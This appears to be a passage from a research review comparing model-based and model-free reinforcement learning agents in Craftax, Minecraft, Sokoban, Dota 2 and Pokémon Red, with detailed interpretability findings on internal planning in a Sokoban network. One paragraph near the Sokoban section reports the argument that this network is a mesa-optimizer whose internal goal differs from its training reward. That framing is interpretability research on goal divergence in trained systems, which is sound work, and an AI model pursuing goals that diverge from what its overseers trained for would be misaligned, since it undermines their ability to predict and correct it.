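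Dedieu and colleagues built both a model-free and a model-based agent for Craftax-classic and gave each 1 million steps. The model-free agent uses PPO with a memory of past observations. The model-based agent adds a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which predicts future frames. It works as follows:

1. Play 96 steps in each of 48 copies of the game, and update the policy with PPO on this real experience.
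2. Train the transformer on stored play.
3. After the first 200,000 real steps, also generate 20-step rollouts with the transformer and update the policy on them.

In the table, reward is the average success rate across the achievements, and score is the geometric mean of those rates, which falls sharply if an agent almost never unlocks some achievements. The human, Dreamer and IRIS results come from the original Crafter, which may differ slightly.

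| Player | Model-based? | Reward (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 65.0 | 50.5 |
| Dedieu and colleagues' best model-based agent | yes | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Dedieu and colleagues' best model-free agent | no | 55.5 | 16.8 |
| Dreamer | yes | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| IRIS, an earlier transformer agent | yes | 25.0 | 6.7 |

The best model-based agent leads the best model-free one by 12 points, but that lead depends on design details. Dedieu and colleagues' first model-based version scored 31.9%, 24 points below the model-free agent. Most of the later improvement came from mixing real and simulated experience and from changing how the model encodes images.

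The final model cuts each image into squares of 7×7 pixels, matching the tiles the game draws. The reward fell to 45.6% with 9×9 squares, well below the model-free agent's, and to 55.0% without the real experience, about level with the model-free agent's. It fell to 33.5% when simulated training began at once, before the model was accurate.

The model-free agent is sensitive too. Removing its memory cost it 14 points, more than the whole gap between the two approaches.

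Both agents use a surprisingly low discount factor, γ = 0.925, which gives a discount horizon of about 13 steps, though a Crafter episode can run for thousands. A reward 20 steps away, at the end of a simulated rollout, has only 21% of its full weight. The strongest agents at this budget therefore treat a long survival game as a series of very short tasks. This works because each achievement gives an immediate reward and usually prepares for the next one.

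### Where the chains break

The model-based agent beats the human experts on reward but reaches only about half their score. An agent that always unlocked 15 of the 22 achievements and never unlocked the other seven would have a reward of 68% and a score of 22%, which is close to the model-based agent's results. The human experts are less reliable on the easy achievements but succeed at the hard ones more often. The hardest achievements require a chain of earlier steps. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron, and a table and furnace nearby.

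The full Craftax extends these chains and has a maximum reward of 226, compared with 22 in Craftax-classic. After 1 million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' model-based agent earned 5.4% of the maximum and their model-free agent 4.6%. The model-based agent earned 17% more than the model-free one in the full game, compared with 21% more in Craftax-classic. The relative gap was no wider in the much longer game, but neither agent got far enough in 1 million steps to reach the longest chains.

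### More data

Given far more data, model-free agents can pass the results that model-based agents reach in 1 million steps. In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews and colleagues report that PPO earned about 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-classic after 1 billion steps, so a model-based agent could beat it by at most about 10 percentage points at that budget. In the full game, PPO with memory earned only about 15% of the maximum after 1 billion steps.

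Model-based agents have also improved with data between these budgets. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports that its agent passed the human experts' score within 10 million steps of Crafter and unlocked every achievement at least once.

A similar pattern appears in DMLab, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks in mazes and rooms. After 100 million steps, Dreamer reached 71% of the human level, while the model-free agent IMPALA reached 31%. IMPALA reached 66% after 1 billion steps and 85% after 10 billion, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much data to match Dreamer's score.

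These results don't show what a model-based agent would do with the same billions of steps, and the compute required makes that comparison difficult. Dedieu and colleagues' model-based agent took almost 13 hours on eight graphics processors to train for 1 million steps, while their model-free agent took 15 minutes on one. At those speeds, 1 billion steps would take the model-based agent about 17 months and the model-free agent about 10 days. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the model-based advantage in these games is mainly that it needs less data, which matters less when a simulator can produce data quickly.

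### Minecraft diamonds from scratch

Minecraft's diamond task has the longest episodes of any test here, up to 36,000 steps. Hafner and colleagues reward twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond. The agent first collects wood and turns it into planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. It can then use the wooden pickaxe to dig cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and smelt iron ore into ingots for the iron pickaxe that mines diamonds. The agent also receives a reward of 0.01 for each heart of health it gains and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses.

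Hafner and colleagues made the task easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single action, instead of moving a mouse through menus, and by making blocks break faster than in the normal game. Breaking a block normally can require holding a button for hundreds of steps. An agent that keeps pressing with probability 0.9 at each step would hold the button for 200 steps about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Following earlier work, they considered holding a button that long infeasible for an agent that chooses its actions at random.

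Dreamer trained for 100 million steps in Minecraft with its default settings and was compared with three model-free agents. IMPALA and Rainbow, a Q-learning agent with replay, used settings tuned specifically for Minecraft, while PPO used settings tuned to work across many tasks. The average return is close to the number of milestones an agent reaches in an episode.

| Agent | Average return | Diamonds in any run? |
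|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | yes, in all ten |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | no |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | no |
| PPO | 5.1 | no |

The result is a success for model-based learning, but Dreamer's advantage looks larger when measured in diamonds than in returns. Dreamer reaches two more milestones than IMPALA, and IMPALA reaches two more than PPO, although both are model-free. At the end of training, Dreamer found a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. Since its return was 9.1, it reached the eleven earlier milestones about 83% of the time on average. Like the Crafter agents, it reliably completed most of the chain but rarely reached the end.

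The model-based lead is clearest late in the chain, where agents have the least experience. An agent that finds iron once in many episodes has few chances to learn from that event. Dreamer can store the event, learn from every image around it, and simulate many ways it could continue. Replay alone doesn't explain the lead, because Rainbow also replays its experience and did worse than IMPALA, which mostly learns from recent play.

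### Learning from human video

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker et al., 2022) trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos, after a separate network had guessed the players' key presses and mouse movements. Model-free reinforcement learning then improved the policy. The agent acts through the mouse and keyboard and never uses a model to predict the results of its actions.

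*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that training used 70,000 hours of video and over 230,000 in-game hours of reinforcement learning. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, found diamonds in 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe, the task's final goal, in 2%. This model-free agent found diamonds at 50 times Dreamer's rate on a comparably long task.

The two results do not measure the gap between model-based and model-free learning, because the training conditions differed. Dreamer trained for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. VPT's agent had more than 160 times as much practice and also learned from human videos. Hafner and colleagues report that VPT used 720 graphics processors for 9 days and Dreamer used one for 9 days. VPT's interface was harder, but its rewards gave more guidance. According to *GROOT* (2023), VPT relied on carefully designed intermediate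 rewards, and the resulting agent lost most of its skills outside diamond mining.

Imitating human play mattered most at the start of the task. When Baker and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a randomly initialized network instead of one trained to imitate human players, the agent earned almost no reward. Human players take about 1,390 actions to make their first wooden tools, and random mouse movements almost never produce one.

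*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that reinforcement learning also failed to learn even the early steps towards a pickaxe when it started from VPT's general model, which was trained to imitate a large amount of human play. The researchers thought this was mainly because the model often failed to craft items. They didn't have this problem when they started from a version trained further on the first few minutes of human games, in which players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools.

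In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the agent was trained further to imitate recordings of contractors playing the opening minutes of the game. Before any reinforcement learning, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and collected 7 times as many logs. The additional demonstrations made useful early actions common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them, but didn't shorten the task or change how the agent assigned credit for distant rewards.

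### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 combines human data with a learned model. Hafner and colleagues set it the task of finding diamonds without ever playing the game during training, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its training has three phases:

1. Train a transformer to predict the next video frame from past frames and actions.
2. Teach the same network to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards, for several tasks.
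3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts that the network generates.

In the last phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitation. This limits how far the agent can move into situations the model has never seen, which matters because the agent can't collect new data to correct the model's mistakes.

Hafner and colleagues also changed the model to slow the growth of compounding error. Models of this type often predict the difference between a clean image and random noise, which they found could introduce small errors that add up over a long video. Dreamer 4 instead predicts the clean image's code. During rollouts, it also adds slight noise to the past frames it uses as input, so that it depends less on their exact details. A learned value function, with the same discount factor of 0.997 as before, still has to estimate rewards beyond the end of each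 rollout.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, and that it substantially outperformed VPT's imitation-only agent with a hundredth of the data. This is evidence that an agent can learn more from a fixed set of recordings by using a model. But the two agents also differ in their networks and their use of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

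| | Dreamer | VPT | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a learned model | yes | no | yes |
| Human play | none | 70,000 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Agent's own play | about 1,400 hours | over 230,000 hours | none |
| Actions | simplified | mouse and keyboard | mouse and keyboard |

### How much of the difficulty is length?

Intermediate rewards probably contribute most to these successes. Dreamer's discount horizon is far too short for the diamond's reward to influence decisions at the start of an episode, but the milestone rewards divide the task into a sequence of shorter ones. If only the diamond were rewarded, Dreamer's model would initially predict no reward anywhere, as MuZero's does in Montezuma's Revenge.

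Results on Deep Sea, a small diagnostic task, suggest that Dreamer's model gives it no particular ability to find a reward it has never seen. The agent must cross a grid to reach a treasure. Only one sequence of moves gets there, and each correct move carries a small penalty. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer and PPO both scored 0.00. Bootstrapped DQN, a model-free agent that explores by keeping several different value estimates, scored 1.00.

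Exploration explains much of why human play and simplified controls matter. PPO learned to reach about five milestones with the simplified controls, while VPT's model-free learner achieved almost nothing from scratch with a mouse and keyboard. Both tasks run at 20 steps per second and require thousands of steps, so length can't explain the difference. The better explanation is that an untrained agent is more likely to stumble on the first few rewards with simplified controls.

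Another diagnostic task, Umbrella Length, comes closer to isolating the effect of length. The agent decides once at the start whether to take an umbrella, and learns only at the end whether that was right. The test varies the number of steps in between, when the agent's actions don't matter, so it lengthens the reward delay without adding decisions. PPO scored 0.87, Dreamer 0.78 and DQN 0.39. These scores are averages over all the lengths, so they don't show whether the gap changes as the delay grows. But they provide no evidence that a learned model is needed to connect an early decision with a late reward. Dreamer did much better than DQN, a one-step Q-learner, as TD learning theory would predict, and slightly worse than PPO, whose targets combine many real rewards.

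## Evidence of internal planning in Sokoban agents

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it plans, because a high score on a task, such as PPO's on Umbrella Length, doesn't show whether it does. The networks they have studied most thoroughly in this way are those of agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Three conditions for planning

In reinforcement learning, planning when acting usually means consulting an explicit model, as MuZero does. No model-free agent could meet that definition, whatever happened inside its network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use three conditions that don't mention a model:

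1. The agent forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which action it takes.

Each condition rules out something that could be mistaken for planning. A habit responds only to the current situation and forms no sequence. A network might produce a whole route because the layout looks familiar, without checking whether the route is possible. A network's activity might also reveal where the agent will go next even though this information has no effect on the choice.

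### The game

The agent moves around an 8×8 grid, in which some squares are walls, and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The agent can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. The game doesn't indicate when a level has become unsolvable.

In Bush and colleagues' version of Sokoban, the agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and loses 1 for pushing a box off. It gains 10 points for finishing the level and loses 0.01 at every step. An episode ends after 115 to 120 steps if the agent hasn't finished. The discount factor is 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps, so a finishing bonus 60 steps away is worth about 1.6 points after discounting.

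Sokoban is a common test of planning because mistakes are permanent and often look like good moves at first. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching while acting added about 12 points to MuZero's Sokoban score.

### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They gave it a large, flexible network with no particular planning algorithm built in, and relied on ordinary model-free training to produce planning if it was useful.

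Their design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a layer whose memory is a grid, with a place for each square of the board. The layer updates every place with the same small filter, which covers only that place and its neighbours. The most studied version has three such layers and runs through them three times before each action, for nine layer updates in total. The memory carries over to the next step. To help information travel, the top layer feeds back into the bottom one, and each layer also receives a summary of the whole board.

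Bush and colleagues trained this network on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps, using IMPALA's model-free method. It then solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind.

Stephen Chung, Scott Niekum and David Krueger compared DRC with MuZero in 2024. Bush and colleagues, who include two of these researchers, cite the work as showing that DRC outperforms MuZero in Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, cite it but say only that DRC rivals MuZero, and neither description gives the size of the gap. Still, a model-free agent that performs at least comparably to a tree-search agent in Sokoban is a good candidate for internal planning.

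### Time to think

The Sokoban board changes only when the agent moves, so researchers can give DRC more computation by holding it still for the first few steps of a level. In each of these "thinking steps", the network runs through its layers three more times on the same board.

DRC solves more levels when it gets extra thinking steps before acting, whereas a network that had only learned habits should gain little from them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC's solve rate improved by 4.7% when it received the first image ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compared eight thinking steps with none throughout training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network could by then solve more of the medium levels without extra thinking steps.

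Bush and colleagues designed a sharper test, in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor and a second box and target lie at the far end. The agent starts beside the first box. If it pushes that box onto that target, it earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor and can never reach the second box. To solve the level, it has to push the first box out of the way instead.

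These levels had corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. With the shortest corridor, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to solve at least half with 10 squares, and three with 14.

This is evidence against the agent having only learned a habit of keeping entrances clear. The right first move is the same for every corridor length, so an agent with that habit would do equally well on all four. A search that works along the corridor would need more time for a longer one. Long corridors may also be rarer in the training levels, but that wouldn't explain why standing still solves the problem.

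### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's memory because behaviour alone can't show what the network does during a pause. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Their probes compute only weighted sums, so they have little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

The researchers trained the probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers recorded 3,000 episodes to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them.

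The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the five answers, for probes that read the network's second layer and for probes that read the board itself. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and rarely gives that answer when it is wrong.

| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Network memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Network memory, 3×3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
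| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The comparison with the board favors the network, because a probe that sees a single square of the board cannot detect where the other walls and targets are. The more informative result is that the probes of the network barely improve when they see more squares. The 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square are almost enough to predict which way a box will leave that square, perhaps dozens of steps later.

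Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions to take in one step, two steps and so on. Probes that read an entire layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network seems to store its plan as a map of routes instead.

### How the plan develops

In the decoded map, routes grew over successive runs through the layers, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they met. Several routes grew at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches for a path from both ends, whereas MuZero's tree search only works forwards.

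The maps also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating its plans. In one level, the first plan was to push a box through a corridor by the shortest route. That couldn't work because the box would have shut the agent out of part of the level, and within a few runs the network had switched to a longer route. In another level, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could go nowhere else, and the network changed its plan to send the other to a different target.

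The network also showed signs of planning on unfamiliar levels. It formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with no agent, and on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained with four. When Bush and colleagues added a wall in the middle of a planned route, the plan went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

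These are selected examples in hand-made levels, so they illustrate evaluation without showing how often it happens. In a larger test of 1,000 episodes, the agent stood still for five steps while the network ran through its layers 15 extra times. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became steadily more accurate over those 15 runs.

Accuracy here means agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so a plan could follow a bad route and still score well. But the extra runs also help the agent solve levels, and the two effects develop together. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved every million steps during early training, and found that the copies with the clearest plans also gained most from thinking steps.

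### Changing the plan changes the behaviour

Bush and colleagues tested the third condition, that a plan must affect what the agent does, by altering the plan inside the network. A trained probe has a direction in activation space for each answer, and adding the direction for "left" to the network's memory for a square makes the network represent "left" there.

The researchers built two kinds of level in which the agent normally takes a short route. In the first, the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path. In the second, it can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. At every step, the researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route. They also wrote the appropriate direction onto the first square of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the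 long route.

There were 200 levels of each kind. The table gives the success rate for each layer of the network, next to the results for probes with random directions of similar size.

| Layer | Agent takes long path | Same, random probe | Box takes long route | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

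This is strong evidence that the plan guides the agent, although a disturbance alone can sometimes produce the same effect. Results for the agent's path varied by more than 30 percentage points between random probes, so some of those probes must have worked often. Part of the effect probably comes from driving the agent off the short route. When the researchers left out the "never" signals, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The 200 levels of each kind are rotated and mirrored copies of 25 designs, so they offer less variety than the number suggests.

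In another experiment, Bush and colleagues instead improved the agent's play, using 200 blocked-corridor levels that it could not solve without thinking steps. Writing the right direction onto one or two squares, such as the corridor entrance, allowed the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. A signal that merely accompanied the agent's decisions would be unlikely to have this effect.

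AI systems have since repeated part of the analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave a group of AI research agents the question, the game and a trained network, but withheld the answers and blocked web access. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents' reports contained 8.33 of these on average. The agents were best at finding signs of future moves, weaker at interventions, and didn't discover that the network searches from both ends. This adds only a little support, because Stephen Chung worked on both papers and the original results may have been in the AI models' training data. But recall can't fully explain the agents' results, since a rival research system running on the same AI models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

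### Path channels

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism by studying the weights of a DRC network trained for 2 billion steps.

Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which makes 96 grids. The researchers call these grids channels and could read most of them directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They labelled 59 channels as path channels, of which 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mark the positions of objects, hold the next action, or have no clear meaning.

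Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened and then passes it to the short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing those channels' memory at every step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current image. This cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. There are 59 path channels, so to compare equal numbers they also erased the memory of a random 37 of them. This cut the rate by 41.3%, about four times the effect of the other channels.

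Changing the channels also steered the agent's next action more reliably than using probes. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe, and changing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. The researchers argue that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. A good probe score is therefore weaker evidence than a successful intervention.

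### How the network extends a route

The network starts a plan by marking a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent. It then extends each mark with filters that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. A simple example is a single row of squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6.

1. The image puts a "right" mark on square 1, where the box is, and another on square 5, from which a push would put the box on the target.
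2. A forward filter copies the mark from square 1 to square 2, because a box that goes right from 1 lands on 2. At the same time, a backward filter copies the mark from square 5 to square 4.
3. The next round fills square 3, and the route is complete.

A search from the box alone would have needed four rounds of copying instead of two. Other filters let a route turn by copying a mark from one direction's channel to another's. These filters are weaker than the ones that extend a route straight ahead, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight.

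These filters encode where a box ends up after a push. Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, which stops routes from growing through them. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game, even though its training was model-free and did not require it to predict the next state.

When a route hits a dead end, the same filters undo it. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20×20 level:

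1. The route grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could go straight on or turn. The straight filters are stronger, so it went straight on.
2. It reached a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.
3. The negative number at the second wall spread back along the route and weakened it as far as the junction.
4. The other branch now had the stronger signal. It grew and met the route coming from the box.

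As a check, the researchers changed the negative numbers at the second wall into positive ones, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the check on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned step had faded next to a negative number. Making that number positive kept the step in the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower partly because those channels also use negative numbers to choose between routes. When a box could go down or right, the stronger direction suppresses the other. Without the filters that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

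These details all come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same parts in four others trained from different random weights, using an automatic method to label the channels. They found path channels and extension filters in all four, and competition between directions in most, but they didn't repeat the whole analysis.

### Does the network evaluate its plans?

The second condition is the hardest to settle because the network evaluates routes so simply. Its filters predict where a box will go and remove routes that hit walls, but they don't appear to add up rewards. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1 points, so a short route was worth more than a long one. Yet the strength of a route in the path channels doesn't depend on its length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect first.

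Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

MuZero's search, by contrast, estimates how much reward each path will bring. Someone who thinks planning requires such an estimate would say that DRC finds feasible routes but does not plan. Bush and colleagues require only that a plan's predicted consequences affect whether the agent keeps it. I think there is a good case that DRC plans under their definition, because the interventions at walls show that the agent drops a plan it predicts will fail and can then form another.

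Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the agent's network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also argue that its goal differs harmlessly from its training reward, since the goal does not include route length. The mesa-optimizer claim depends on counting "connect boxes to targets" as the network's goal, and it is subject to the same dispute about evaluation.

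The account also leaves some behavior unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and comes back to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan it picks.

### A network shaped like its game

DRC's memory has one place for each square of the board, and its filters pass information between neighbouring squares. This architecture suits Sokoban, where what happens on a square depends on the squares around it, although nobody programmed the search. An agent without this advantage might need much more training to learn such a search, or might never learn it.

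Bush and colleagues tested how much of the design was necessary:

- With one layer and nine runs per step, the agent solved 84.9% of new levels after 100 million training steps. Five thinking steps added only 0.8% on medium levels.
- With nine layers and a single run, it solved 94.2% after the same amount of training, and thinking steps added 5.3%.
- They also trained a ResNet, a network of 24 blocks without any memory between steps. Its plans became clearer from layer to layer, with box routes clearest at around layer 10 and the agent's own path at around layer 16.

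In all three, probes found future moves, and interventions could redirect the agent. So planning in Sokoban doesn't require repeated runs or a memory. But all of these networks keep the grid layout from layer to layer. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer or a network with an ordinary, unstructured memory might learn a different algorithm.

The evidence is weaker in Minipacman, the maze game from Hamrick and colleagues' experiments. Bush and colleagues trained the standard DRC network on a version of it, and probes found little sign of a plan for the whole episode. The probes were better at predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, and the decoded routes often led to a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. Large parts of these plans changed as the agent moved. Bush and colleagues call the results very preliminary and report no interventions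 for this game.

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and every push has a predictable result, so a 50-step plan stays valid until the agent has carried it out. In games where other characters also move, a detailed long plan soon goes out of date.

### How far the plans reach

The network's plans are limited in length. DRC trained on boards of 10×10 squares, including the outer wall. Taufeeque and colleagues ran it on larger boards, which required replacing its final layer with a small classifier that reads the next action from the last memory layer. On a winding level of adjustable size, the agent succeeded on boards up to 15×15 and failed on larger ones. On a 40×40 board, the marks faded as the route grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

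Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve the winding level at sizes up to 25×25. The search procedure could therefore work over greater distances, but training had made the signal only as strong as the training levels required. Larger multipliers could make the plan unstable, and on much larger boards it faded again. A model-free agent that learns to plan on short tasks may not plan on longer ones, even when the rules are the same.

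Sokoban episodes are also short, at most 120 steps. The longest Atari episode is more than 200 times as long, and the longest Minecraft episode is 300 times as long. The corridor levels vary length more cleanly than most experiments do, but only up to 14 squares.

The Sokoban studies show that model-free training can produce planning when choices are hard, the whole situation is visible, and outcomes are certain. They give much less reason to expect planning in a task that is long because it contains thousands of easy decisions.

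## Whether other model-free agents plan on long tasks

A Sokoban level lasts at most 120 steps, but some model-free agents have succeeded on tasks that last 10,000 steps or more. If those agents plan internally, long tasks may well favour learned search. Otherwise, habits and good value estimates can be enough for very long tasks.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight until one destroys the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the agent acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned.

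OpenAI trained the agent with PPO on games against current and older copies of itself. The agent never searches. Each of the five characters has its own copy of the network, which updates a memory at every step. Hand-written rules determine some choices, such as the order in which characters buy items. The agent also earns reward for collecting resources and loses it when a character dies, and Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for successful training.

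Training uses short stretches of play. PPO's targets rely mostly on real rewards from about the next 20 steps, less than 3 seconds of the game, and on the value function after that. Rewards minutes away still affected the agent's play. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a discount horizon of 3 minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. The further-trained agent's win rate against the original rose with the horizon, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes, or 2,700 to 5,400 steps), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

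This study is one of the few that lengthen the discount horizon while keeping the task the same, and it is good evidence that a model-free agent can learn from rewards thousands of steps away. The agent doesn't need to plan to do this, because a value function can learn that a team that loses its towers early usually loses the game, without simulating the 20 minutes in between. The study includes no model-based agent, so it can't measure the gap between the two kinds.

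### Reading OpenAI Five's next targets

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the agent's memory. They trained small neural networks, called decoders, to predict from this memory how soon an event would happen, such as the player destroying a tower, the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings, or the player reaching a certain part of the map. A decoder's target is 1 just before the event and shrinks slightly with every step further back, to about 0.37 two minutes before the event.

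Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. Decoders for later versions of the agent predicted objectives more accurately and further ahead. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or about 225 to 675 steps. In the second game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower 27 seconds before the team approached it. When an enemy later came to defend the next tower, the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

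The memory clearly contains information about the near future, but that is weak evidence of a plan. Raiman and colleagues compared the decoders only with decoders for earlier versions of the agent, not with decoders that saw only the state of the game. The state alone might allow similar predictions, because a team in Dota 2 has to destroy the outer towers on a path before the inner ones, and five characters walking towards a tower will probably attack it. The decoders had hidden layers, so they could have computed such a forecast from a good description of the present in the agent's memory. The probes in the Sokoban studies were much simpler, and Bush and colleagues compared them with probes that read the board.

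The decoders also predicted the enemy's objectives, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training, long after predictions of the team's own objectives had levelled off. The agent doesn't choose what the enemy attacks, so some of the decoded information must be a forecast rather than an intention. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the memory to see whether the team would attack a different tower.

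### Pokémon Red

Short-sighted choices hurt the player more in Pokémon Red, a 1996 adventure game, than in most games that researchers use. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures, and trains them to beat a series of opponents called gym leaders. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) trained PPO on roughly the first fifth of the story. An episode starts with a limit of 10,240 steps, and each completed event, such as an important battle, adds 2,048 more.

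The agent beat the first gym leader, Brock, in 99% of test episodes, reached the second gym's city in 85%, and beat the second gym leader in only 27%. It needed about 25,000 steps to reach the second gym's city, while skilled human players needed about 11,000.

Most of this success depended on rewards for small achievements. The agent earned 2 points for each event and 0.005 for each new place it visited, plus rewards for healing and for raising its creatures' levels. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for new places, the agent barely left its starting town and reached no milestones. When they made that reward ten times larger, it explored almost constantly and rarely beat Brock.

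In one experiment, the agent chose its first creature. It always took Charmander, although Squirtle is better against Brock, because Charmander is one button press closer. The discount factor of 0.997 explains this choice. Picking a creature earns an event reward of 2, and waiting one more step reduces its value by 0.3%, or 0.006. Brock is more than 3,000 steps away, so the reward of 2 for beating him is worth only about 0.00024 at the moment of choice. Even if the choice decided whether the agent ever beat Brock, saving one button press would be worth about 25 times as much.

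This shows that an agent can complete a long task while ignoring long-term consequences, if enough rewards arrive along the way. It doesn't show that the agent can't plan, because a perfect planner with the same discount factor would also choose Charmander.

Some of the agent's failures came from a lack of memory rather than a lack of foresight. One quest requires the agent to complete three simple interactions in order without leaving a house. Among agents without memory that had the fastest game settings, 71% visited the house but only 19% finished the quest. Among agents with recurrent memory, 49% reached the city and 48% finished the quest.

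No agent got past a tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove it, a player has to get an item, teach a move to a creature that can learn it, and use that move through a menu, none of which the agent had needed to do before. An agent that understood how these steps fit together could plan them, but PPO would have to find the whole sequence by chance. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) still describes training on this game as brittle, with agents that fall into loops or press menu buttons over and over. Its system adds mechanisms to counter both problems, and its tasks end with the first battle against a rival.

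### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment adapted from Craftax for studying a model-free agent as biologists study a foraging animal. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96×96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and it earns more reward when more of its four levels (health, food, water and energy) are above half. Cows gather in patches, and once the agent has eaten the cows in a patch, it has to leave and come back later. An episode can last up to 100,000 steps, although the agent usually dies sooner.

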